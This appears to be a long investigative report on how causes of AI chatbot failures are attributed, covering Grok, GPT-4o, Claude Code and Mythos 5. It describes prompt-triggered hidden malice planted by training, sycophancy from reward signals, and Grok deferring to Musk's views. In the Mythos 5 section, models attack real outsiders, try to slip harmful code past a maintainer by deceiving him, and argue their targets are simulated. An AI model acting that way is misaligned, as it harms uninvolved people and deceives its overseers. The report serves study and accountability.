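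In this experiment, the lines in the prompt triggered malice only in the specially trained copies, which showed little of it without a prompt to activate it. An engineer who had only those copies could have removed the lines, seen the malice disappear and correctly reported that the lines had caused it. To discover that the training also mattered, the engineer would have had to give the lines to ordinary GPT-4.1 as well.

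Dubiński and colleagues suggest how training could leave such a disposition. A model trained on bad examples can become worse overall, or only in contexts like those of the examples. Adding good examples or an inoculation prompt mostly counteracts the overall change but can leave the context-dependent one in place. They also gave 10,000 examples of good behavior to a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. It then passed the standard test almost perfectly but still gave some malicious answers when a system prompt asked it to format its replies as code.

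The words that activate the disposition can be hard to predict. In an experiment with a hidden Hitler persona, the researchers trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data and under the same inoculation prompt, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They excluded one copy in which the inoculation had failed. Under the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the remaining copies never answered "Hitler" when asked their name, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A developer who tested only one copy could have concluded that the prompt was safe when it often triggered the persona in another.

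A conditionally misaligned model could misbehave as the public bot but not in private chat, because the two received different text. The reports that Grok's private chat was unaffected in July 2025 are therefore compatible with the conjecture that xAI had fine-tuned the model badly, though they had seemed to count against it. The study doesn't show that Grok was such a model. The researchers made GPT-4.1 conditionally misaligned on purpose, and nobody outside xAI knows what Grok's training data contained.

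Ordinary GPT-4.1 behaved well when given xAI's lines, which fits Mowshowitz's prediction that a similar line would not have made ChatGPT behave like Grok. But this is only limited evidence that the lines are harmless to a sound model. One of them told the model to reflect the tone of a post, and the test questions were not posts and had no hateful tone to reflect. A proper test would need to include the kind of thread in which Grok failed.

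### The test that would decide the matter

No one appears to have published a test of the full July 2025 instructions on Grok 3 or any other model. The experiment with GPT-4.1 comes closest, but it did not include the third line that xAI blamed, the other eight appended instructions, the bot's own system prompt or any thread from X. Kröger and Barkett could not test the May 2025 instruction because xAI never published it.

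The July instructions are public, and Grok 3 was still available through xAI's API seven months after the incident. Both Scarso and colleagues and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used it in February 2026. Outsiders could have tried running it with the July instructions, though the API version may not have had the same weights as the bot.

A decisive test would use three models: the version of Grok that was answering on X on July 7, the version from before Musk's announcement on July 4, and a comparable model from another company. Each would run with the May 16 system prompt and with the July 6 revision, both with and without the eleven appended instructions, for a total of twelve combinations. The researchers would show each combination the same 40 threads, half hostile and half ordinary, with the search results that the bot would have received. They would choose the threads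 before seeing any replies, so that they don't select only the ones that had already gone wrong. People who did not know which combination had produced a reply would decide whether it was abusive.

With 50 replies per thread, the test would need 24,000 replies, less than half the number Dubiński and colleagues collected from their eight trained copies in the experiment with xAI's lines. Each combination would produce 1,000 replies to hostile threads, so if its true rate of abusive replies were 1%, at least one would almost certainly appear.

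The possible results would support different explanations:

| If abusive replies become common | The likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In all three models once the appended instructions are present | xAI's account is largely right, and most models would have been vulnerable |
| In both versions of Grok but not in the other company's model | Grok had a weakness from training that was older than the July 4 update |
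| Only in the July version of Grok | A change to the weights had made the instructions dangerous |
| Only when the July 6 prompt and the appended instructions are both present | xAI omitted a contributing cause from its explanation |
| In ordinary threads as well as hostile ones | The bot did not need hateful users to provoke it |

More than one of these could be true. If the appended instructions mattered, a second round could test every combination of the three lines that xAI blamed, with the other eight instructions kept in place.

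Outsiders testing a company's model would have to write the hostile threads themselves or reconstruct them from screenshots, and they would not know exactly which posts and search results the bot had read. Comparing the two versions of Grok would be possible only if xAI had kept the weights.

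## Four incidents with other or mixed causes

After a public failure, a developer usually fixes its chatbot before anyone runs a controlled test, so the fix often becomes the main evidence about the cause, and it can be misleading. In four incidents between April 2025 and July 2026, developers or investigators afterward changed a model's instructions or context, although other factors had partly or wholly caused the failure.

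### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend and edited the system prompt late Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

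OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, such as new ways of using memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

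An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user asks for an opinion on a plan to sell the house and open a candle shop. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 15% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by about 0.73 to 0.65. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65. If engineers add two signals that each favor flattery this much and each count for 15%, either one looks harmless when tested alone, but together they make the flattering answer score higher. OpenAI similarly reported that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

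The company called this an "early assessment" and published no measurements. It could have tested the idea by training the model again without the user ratings, an expensive kind of ablation. Outsiders could observe the flattery while the new version was live, but they couldn't repeat the training because they didn't have the reward signals or their relative weights. Willison (2025) had criticized OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. The longer statement describes OpenAI's training and testing in detail but doesn't establish which change caused the flattery.

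The rollback is better evidence. OpenAI reported that answers became more balanced after it restored the earlier model, which implicates the update as a whole but does not separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes in the update. OpenAI did not disclose whether it kept the Sunday prompt edit after the rollback, so the flattering version and its replacement may have differed in prompt as well as model.

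### Why a successful patch does not prove the cause

OpenAI said the Sunday prompt edit reduced much of the harm but gave no figures. Even a large reduction would not have shown that the old prompt caused the harm.

| Flattering answers per 100 (invented) | Old prompt | Prompt with a new line against flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | 5 | 3 |
| Model after the update | 40 | 15 |

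The new weights caused flattery to rise from 5 to 40 times in 100, since the old prompt was in place both before and after the update. Someone who saw only the second row might blame the old prompt, because flattery fell by more than half when the prompt changed. The new line in the prompt helps because an instruction can restrain a tendency whether it came from training, another instruction or a web page.

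Training can likewise hide a fault in a prompt. If a badly worded instruction makes a chatbot rude, engineers could train the model to stay polite despite it, but the instruction would still have caused the rudeness.

Undoing a change reveals more about the cause of a fault than adding a new instruction does. If a fault begins after an edit and ends when engineers reverse only that edit, the edit was probably the trigger. Ending the fault with a new instruction shows only that the behavior responds to instructions. A replay test with the suspected change restored would provide even stronger evidence than a reversal.

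The list of remedies is also a poor guide to the cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its "core training techniques and system prompts", so a reader who inferred the cause from the remedies would have had to blame both.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions, July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 the day after it shut down the @grok bot. Grok 4 showed users the steps of its research, and they soon noticed that some of those steps were searches for Musk's opinions. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) describes a test with the question "Should we colonize Mars?" Grok 4 began by looking up Musk's latest posts on the subject, then gave his view as its main answer.

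Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and researcher, asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and saw it check Musk's posts first. On the New York mayoral election, Grok looked at the polls, searched for Musk's view and found that he had not mentioned the race. It then noted that one candidate's plan to raise the minimum wage might conflict with Musk's vision.

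It was reasonable to suspect a hidden instruction, since an xAI employee had added one in February to protect Musk. When AFP asked, Grok denied that consulting Musk was "a default or mandated step". This denial is weak evidence for the same reasons that Grok's confessions in May were weak evidence.

xAI gave its explanation on July 15, in a statement that Willison (2025) recorded. When a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. It also knew that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. By this account nobody had instructed it to consult Musk. The model worked out whose opinion to adopt from the name of its maker.

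The tests are consistent with this. AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's views on some questions but left him out of most answers, and in every example in its report, Grok was asked for a position on a contested matter. A model looking for an opinion to adopt would behave this way, but so would a model with an instruction that applied only to contested matters. Outsiders could not tell which it was, because they could see Grok's searches but not everything it had read before making them. To separate the two explanations, a tester could have given Grok 4 a search tool and a system prompt written from scratch, then asked the same questions. If the searches for Musk continued, an instruction in xAI's own prompt could not be the explanation.

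The other fault xAI described in its statement was that Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler", a meme it had picked up from a web search. The meme came from the @grok bot's posts on July 8. Material from one incident had therefore entered a different model's context and caused a second, after xAI had already repaired the code it blamed for the first.

xAI's remedy for both faults was new text. One added line required Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another instructed it to distrust third-party sources on questions about its own identity and to avoid searching in those cases. xAI later appended the words "even when asked" to this instruction, perhaps because users could still get Grok to search by requesting it.

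A missing instruction is a useful explanation for a failure when there was a particular reason to expect the instruction. Otherwise, an omission could be cited to explain any failure, because every prompt omits countless prohibitions. There was such a reason in the case of the @grok bot, because xAI removed warnings about search results when it revised the bot's prompt on July 6. In the case of Grok 4's searches, the prompt had not told Grok to ignore Musk, but nobody has identified a similar deletion.

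If xAI's account is right, the new lines also did not remove the model's tendency to defer to its maker. A business that used Grok 4 with its own system prompt would not have had those lines.

### Claude Code's decline, March and April 2026

Anthropic's review of its programming assistant, Claude Code, is unusual among these cases because it includes a measurement to support the claim that an instruction caused the problem. But the instruction, which limited the length of the assistant's text, was only one of three causes the company identified. Another was the bug that kept clearing the model's old reasoning.

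The remaining cause was a change to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could raise the setting again, but most kept the default, and some complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent.

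| Change | Where it was made | Period | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Product setting | March 4 to April 7 | Complaints from users, and a slight drop in internal tests |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | Pipeline code | March 26 to April 10 | The bug itself, visible in the code |
| Limits on the length of text | System prompt | April 16 to April 20 | An ablation that showed a 3% drop on one evaluation |

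The prompt line can explain only a small part of the decline. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, about six weeks before the line went live, and had fixed the other two faults before it did. An engineer who started on April 17 and examined only the system prompt would have found a line that measurably harmed the assistant, and would have been right to remove it. But that line would have explained only four days of a problem that had lasted since early March.

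Outsiders also had trouble telling the faults apart. Each fault affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

The 3% drop comes from one evaluation in a larger set, and Anthropic did not publish the size of the set or how much the scores normally vary. If there were 20 evaluations, each with a 5% chance of showing a false drop, the chance of at least one false drop would be about 64%. However, the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If their errors were independent, the chance of both models showing a false drop on at least one of the same evaluations would be only about 5%. The effect is therefore probably real, but it is less clear whether it was large. Anthropic wrote that the line had an "outsized effect on intelligence", which is a strong description of a 3% drop on a single evaluation.

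Anthropic's evidence for the bug includes the faulty code itself, which programmers can read to see what it does, without having to infer the fault from scores. The bug kept removing old reasoning, which stopped the servers from reusing stored text. Anthropic believes this made users reach their usage limits sooner than expected, a complaint that had seemed unrelated. The explanation is more credible because it accounts for both problems. Still, the faulty code was not easy to spot. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the change along with the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

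Outsiders could check part of this by running the same models with and without the length limits, since InfoQ (2026) reprinted the wording and programmers could still reach the models through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's exact result would have been harder to reproduce, because other prompt changes contributed to the drop and the company did not name the evaluation it used to detect it.

Anthropic reported that the API was unaffected throughout. This is useful evidence because the API provided the same models without Claude Code's settings, software and prompt. Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame, which is right as far as the triggers are concerned.

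But the length limits were a response to one model's tendency to write at length. This tendency made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems but also more expensive to run. Anthropic addressed it partly through training and partly through a line in the prompt, and that line made the assistant worse at coding.

### Mythos 5 in a British government test, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it discovered that models in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organizations unrelated to the exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model tried to add harmful code to a public software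 project and deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

UK AISI listed two problems with the task prompt as contributing factors. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt left the model with no permitted way to finish the task. The prompt also lacked instructions to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. But the institute wrote that the mistake "does not fully explain" the behavior, because the model acted the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

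Another possibility was that Mythos 5 had misunderstood its situation. Its written reasoning described the maintainer as a character created for the exercise. If that error caused its actions, correcting it should have stopped them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in October (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a shorter summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and rewrote passages that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to the model's actions. The researchers ran the test 25 times for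 each number of clarifications, and separately asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

Once about four of the clarifications were added, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the exercise. But the clarifications did not change how often it continued, and with all 16 in place it continued in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

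A prohibition in the context therefore had a strong effect on the model's actions, while correct information did not, so the misunderstanding cannot have been the whole reason for the attacks. As with the GPT-4o patch, an instruction greatly reduced behavior that the lack of an instruction does not explain. The model still failed in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's message, where the model might have followed it more reliably.

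Mythos 5 also defended its view of the maintainer with poor arguments. The researchers asked it directly whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' replies, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its replies, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file that people write for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

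To see whether other models behaved similarly, they created 100 simulated exercises and ran each one between two and five times per model.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
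| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The models faced the same exercises, so most of the variation probably comes from the models themselves. But a low rate does not necessarily mean that a model was more careful. When GPT-5.5 stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. The newer Anthropic models often recognized that their conduct was being tested, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 mentioned being tested in only 2% of runs. The result for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

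### A false statement in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents on July 30, in which its models broke into real systems during the company's own cybersecurity tests. The fault in the instructions was more obvious in these cases, because the prompts described the models as having no internet access when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning.

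Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after replaying parts of the recorded runs. When its researchers edited the context to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 described a greater possibility of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

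The replays gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Missing information about the limits of the exercise therefore explains much of what Opus 4.7 did. Both models had received the false statement about internet access, but it explains much less of Mythos 5's behavior.

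Anthropic then looked for the cause in its training and found no single one. Reinforcement learning records contained examples of the same biased reasoning, but these had not become more common as training went on. Adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced the bias, and the company thinks this may be why its newer models do better. As with a prompt edit, the fact that this remedy worked doesn't show that a lack of such exercises caused the bias.

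Outsiders had better access to these investigations than to xAI's. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 run from its own tests. For the British incident, Anthropic and Järviniemi and colleagues studied the unredacted records separately, and UK AISI was sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation group. The institute had a reason to blame the model, while Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, so each could check the other's account for bias. The experiments are harder to repeat because the public cannot use Mythos 5 with its safety filters off. They also relied on another Anthropic model, Opus 5, to simulate the internet's responses and classify the results.

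UK AISI's main remedies were tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. These measures can prevent harm without changing the model or its instructions, so their success would be even weaker evidence about why Mythos 5 acted as it did than a successful prompt edit would be.

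## Training aims, testing and management decisions missing from the accounts

Google and xAI explained what went wrong inside their products, but disclosed little about who wanted the behavior, how they trained the models, or why testing missed the faults. The public evidence on these points varies widely in quality and comes mostly from Musk's posts, press reports on internal documents, unnamed employees and one lawsuit.

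### Musk's complaints and plans for retraining

Musk was unhappy with Grok's politics from the beginning. When conservatives complained about the first version in December 2023, he blamed its training data, writing that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to the newsletter Musk Watch. A year later, Babuschkin said that biased ChatGPT responses had got into Grok's training data, and that xAI had confirmed this as "the primary reason" for Grok's biased answers.

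When Grok leaned left, xAI blamed its training, but after each of the 2025 failures it blamed instructions. Both explanations could be right, since they concern different faults. Still, xAI had already traced one political slant to training, so it had good reason to check whether training had also contributed to the praise of Hitler. If xAI did check, it left the result out of its July statement.

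In June 2025, Musk announced a plan to have Grok revise the whole of human knowledge, filling in gaps and taking out mistakes. Several hours later he asked X users for "politically incorrect" training material. Czopek found that the replies included claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions of people. Musk had asked for true statements, and there is no public evidence that xAI trained Grok on the false ones.

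On July 6, xAI revised Grok's published prompts, a change Saeedy describes as a total rewrite. Musk had promised to retrain Grok, but retraining is slow, so the revision may have been a quick substitute. xAI has not explained why it made the revision.

### The guidance for annotators

Annotators, whom xAI calls AI tutors, review a model's answers, and engineers use their feedback in post-training. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on internal documents describing what xAI's annotators should look for. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, they were advised to mark examples of "woke ideology" and to avoid "social phobias" such as racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. Annotators were also told to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*.

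Guidance like this can change a model without appearing in any prompt. Suppose a user asks whether a bakery should send its staff on a diversity course, and Grok drafts one answer in favor and another against. If annotators regularly mark down answers in favor, training makes such answers less likely. Because the model learns from the ratings without seeing the annotators' rule, it may learn a broader pattern, such as a tendency to discount anything that sounds like a university or a newspaper.

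The summary of the guidance is ambiguous about antisemitism, the topic most relevant to Grok's failure in July. If "avoid" meant that Grok should not express antisemitism, the annotators were training the model against what it later did. If it meant that Grok should avoid the subject, the model may have had little practice recognizing an antisemitic hint and refusing to go along with it. The original documents might show which meaning was intended.

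The guidance also seems to have had limited success. *Grok Grok* describes Grok 3, released that same month, as "rather woke" and extremely critical of Trump and Musk. In June the model was still giving the answer about right-wing violence that annoyed Musk. The documents are good evidence of what xAI wanted, but they don't show how much the training had changed the model by July.

### Why xAI's tests missed both changes

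xAI's full July statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, describes testing in two stages. The company first evaluates a new version of the Grok model by itself, for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to the @grok bot and tests and red-teams the two together, including the bot's system prompt and tools. After release, technical staff monitor the bot and use feedback from X users.

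A tester who tried a dozen ordinary posts would probably have caught the change in May, because Grok brought up South Africa even under posts about baseball and puppies. Most likely, nobody tested it. According to xAI, someone had bypassed the code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes live. The same route apparently avoided testing too, which means that at least one person could change Grok's instructions for X's users without anyone checking the effect. However, xAI published its description of the tests two months later and may have introduced some of them after May.

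The July failure is harder to explain. xAI wrote that it tests "changes to @grok" before releasing them, but the detailed steps it listed all begin with a new version of the model. The July 7 update changed software that ran before the model received its context. Engineers may have treated the update as routine maintenance that didn't need an end-to-end test, although it added eleven instructions to what the bot read. They may have tested the bot on a setup without that software. Or they may have run the full tests and found nothing wrong.

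A full test could have missed the problem because of how xAI chose its test cases. The company wrote that it tests the bot against "the distribution of personas on X", which suggests a sample that resembles the site's actual users. Suppose that 1% of threads are hostile and that the faulty bot replies abusively in 20% of those (both figures are invented). A test on 200 representative threads would have about a 33% chance of producing at least one abusive reply, while a test on 20 hostile threads would have about a 99% chance. A representative sample works for measuring how the bot usually behaves but is inefficient for finding rare, serious failures.

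The July 6 revision changed the bot's system prompt, which xAI explicitly lists among the things it tests. The company has not said whether the revision passed those tests or was released without them.

Members of Congress requested some of this information in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, with answers due by August 11, 2025. They asked whether xAI had followed a different testing process for the May 14 and July 4 updates, whether any signs of antisemitism had appeared beforehand, and if so, why the company had gone ahead. But the letter did not mention the July 6 prompt revision or the July 7 code update, so xAI could have answered every question without mentioning the two changes most likely to have mattered.

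Staffing may also have been a problem. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two unnamed sources who said xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The xAI team worked on major harms such as cyberweapons, so a larger team would not necessarily have tested the bot for hate speech. Safety staff at X also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with concerns about sexualized images. When one organization builds a bot and another hosts it, staff need a clear way to pass on warnings of any kind.

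### Grok 4's missing system card

When xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, it did not publish a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limitations and risks. It had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI had committed to being open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

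Researchers at rival laboratories objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek usually published such cards, Futurism reported. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025) also quotes the phrase "completely irresponsible" from the criticism.

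Marks and Barak work for xAI's competitors, which benefit if customers distrust Grok. Nolan notes that two competitors, OpenAI and Google, had themselves released models before publishing the accompanying cards. But Marks and Barak's central complaint, that xAI had published nothing, was correct, and anyone could check it. The critics could not know whether xAI had done any testing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no results.

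Tests of that kind measure whether a model can help someone with, for example, a biological weapon, not whether it joins in when strangers mock Jewish surnames. A card for Grok 4 would also not have explained the posts, because Grok 3 was the model on X when the bot praised Hitler. The missing cards for Grok 3 and its predecessors matter more. With published hate speech scores from before July, outsiders could have compared the bot's earlier and later behavior.

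xAI published its first model card and a risk management framework in August 2025. xAI (2025) sorts the model behaviors it is concerned about into susceptibility to abuse, harmful tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with dangerous uses such as cyberattacks. One condition for release was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, a threshold that AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* considered nearly irrelevant to catastrophic risk. It would also have been of little use in July, because a bot can be abusive without being dishonest. The company now promises a card for each of its frontier models on its page *Trust & Safety*.

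xAI's critics include a nonprofit as well as competitors. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of AI, gave xAI a failing grade for safety and moved it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On June 9, 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. The complaint presents Kim's side of the dispute, and he would have to prove its claims.

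Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built internal tools for collecting training data and evaluating models. In June 2025, he says, he and Hendrycks began to study Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. Their early work showed biases that called for better training, and Kim warned his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. Kim alleges that Ba dismissed such concerns, saying "AI safety is useless", and resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4. Ba fired him on September 15, days after Kim briefed Musk and shortly before a planned presentation to the company's leaders.

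The complaint also disputes xAI's explanation of the July posts. It attributes them to "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" that xAI meant to counteract a possible bias in its Grok 4 models, when it should have fixed the bias itself. In this account, the instructions are still the cause, but somebody wrote them for a purpose and management chose them over retraining. This fits the July 6 revision better than it fits the deprecated lines that xAI said it had added by accident.

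This part of the complaint should be treated with caution. It refers to Grok 4, although the bot was still running on Grok 3. It doesn't identify the instructions or their author, or allege that Kim worked on the bot or saw the change being made. It also doesn't name the racial groups that Grok supposedly favored, so readers can't tell whether the bias he found resembled the July posts. His account of his own work and warnings seems more reliable, because emails and drafts could confirm it.

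*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reported that neither company had immediately responded to requests for comment. *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (Mekelburg and Arroyo, 2026) reported the same of Ba, who had left xAI in February. No court appears to have ruled on Kim's claims. He is seeking damages, including for lost shares in the company. A week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety announced him as its president. Hendrycks, who opposed the dismissal according to the complaint, is therefore both a likely witness and a colleague of Kim's.

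The complaint says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored his directives. According to Kim, Musk told him that Ba could not name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. If that is true, Ba, the executive supervising Kim's research tools, knew little about how the company judged the results.

### Testing and pressure at Google

In its explanation of the Gemini images, Google promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but did not describe the testing done before it first launched. Several current and former employees have since described pressure to release AI products quickly, though much of what they said concerns Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. The table separates the claims by source and product.

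| Claim | Source | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast" | Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of the Gemini app | Bard |
| Management overruled warnings that would have delayed the launch | WIRED, no source named | Bard |
| Expert reviewers called the chatbot unsafe, and a director edited their responses | An unnamed former employee | Bard |
| Testers asked for more time to fix problems | Unnamed employees | Image generator |
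| The team had warnings of "overdiversification" | Unnamed people close to the project | Gemini |

Hsiao's remark comes from a WIRED article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees, as Quartz reported. The remark confirms the pressure but not that anyone skipped a test. Android Authority, summarizing the same article, says that Google shortened a review that usually took months, and that reviewers working evenings and weekends could not keep up with new models and features. Google replied that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against it. That denial does not rule out warnings from people without such a role.

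The allegation about the edited review comes from Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. It rests on one unnamed person and concerns the chatbot's original launch, about a year before the image failures, so it is weak evidence about those failures.

The reports about the image generator are more relevant. Android Authority mentions only one problem from the testers' request, and it involved the prompt "rapist", not historical figures. More time might have fixed that problem without correcting the images of racially diverse German soldiers. The warning about "overdiversification" that Solana reports is much closer to the fault that users found.

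Solana's account and Brin's remark about insufficient testing point to different management failures. If the team knew about the problem, testing had worked and someone decided to release the feature anyway, but if nobody had tried historical requests, the testing was too narrow. Users often reproduced the failure on the first attempt, so a tester who had requested a single picture of the Founding Fathers would probably have found it. Both accounts could also be partly right, if someone gave a general warning about too much diversity but nobody followed it up by testing historical prompts. Google has not published the test records and launch approvals that would show which of these happened.

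### Reasons for a brief public account

By explaining early what triggered a failure, a company lets users know whether the fault is still active, and it can publish a fuller account later. If it waits for a complete investigation, users lack that information in the meantime. xAI explained the South Africa replies the day after they appeared and the July posts within four days of shutting down the bot. Anthropic needed more than a week just to confirm the bug in Claude Code.

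Some details are also legitimately confidential. If xAI published its hostile test threads, people could train models to pass those specific tests, or look for kinds of abuse the tests don't cover. Complete logs of the July replies would expose posts and accounts belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. Guidance for annotators is valuable to competitors.

Naming the employee who changed a prompt could expose that person to harassment, possibly over an honest mistake or something a manager had ordered. Babuschkin withheld the name in February but disclosed that the person had come from OpenAI, which made identification easier and encouraged readers to blame a rival's culture. Disclosing the person's level of access and whether anyone had requested the change would have been fairer and more informative.

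These considerations don't explain every omission. xAI could have said, without revealing any tests, whether the July 7 update went through end-to-end testing. Google could have said whether its testers had tried requests about historical subjects.

### Evidence for steering and for accident

There is strong evidence that xAI deliberately tried to move Grok's politics to the right. Musk announced the aim, the annotator guidance and prompt revisions served it, and in 2026 a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". But that aim is very different from wanting Grok to praise Hitler. No public evidence shows that anyone at xAI wanted that, and the company shut down the bot and apologized. The July posts are better explained as an unintended result of instructions, some deliberate and some apparently accidental, given to a model that was prone to follow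 them too far.

Engagement may also have been a goal. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk became a constant presence at xAI after leaving his government role in May. According to two unnamed people they cite, he was promoting a metric called "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. One of the instructions that xAI blamed in July was to keep replies engaging, but xAI described it as deprecated, so it may have been older than the metric.

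In May, someone deliberately wrote an instruction about South Africa but probably did not intend it to affect replies about baseball. Those replies exposed the change within hours and made the claim of "white genocide" look ridiculous. Someone trying to promote the claim quietly would have wanted it to come up only where it was relevant. The text that Grok produced for Tufekci does include an instruction to raise the subject even in unrelated replies, but nobody has authenticated it.

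Who that person was is a separate question. Musk had promoted the claim himself, and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, told Siddiqui and colleagues that he often showed her messages asking xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'". But St. Clair was in a custody dispute with Musk, Grok had made degrading images of her, and her quoted remarks don't mention South Africa. Her remarks make it more plausible that Musk intervened in Grok's behavior in general, but they don't connect him to the May 14 change.

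An employee could also have acted without an order. Babuschkin said that the person who added the February instruction had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help". When an owner complains about a product in public, staff may try to please him by guessing what he wants. If that happened in May too, the person who made the edit and the managers who let it go live would share responsibility, even if Musk never asked for it.

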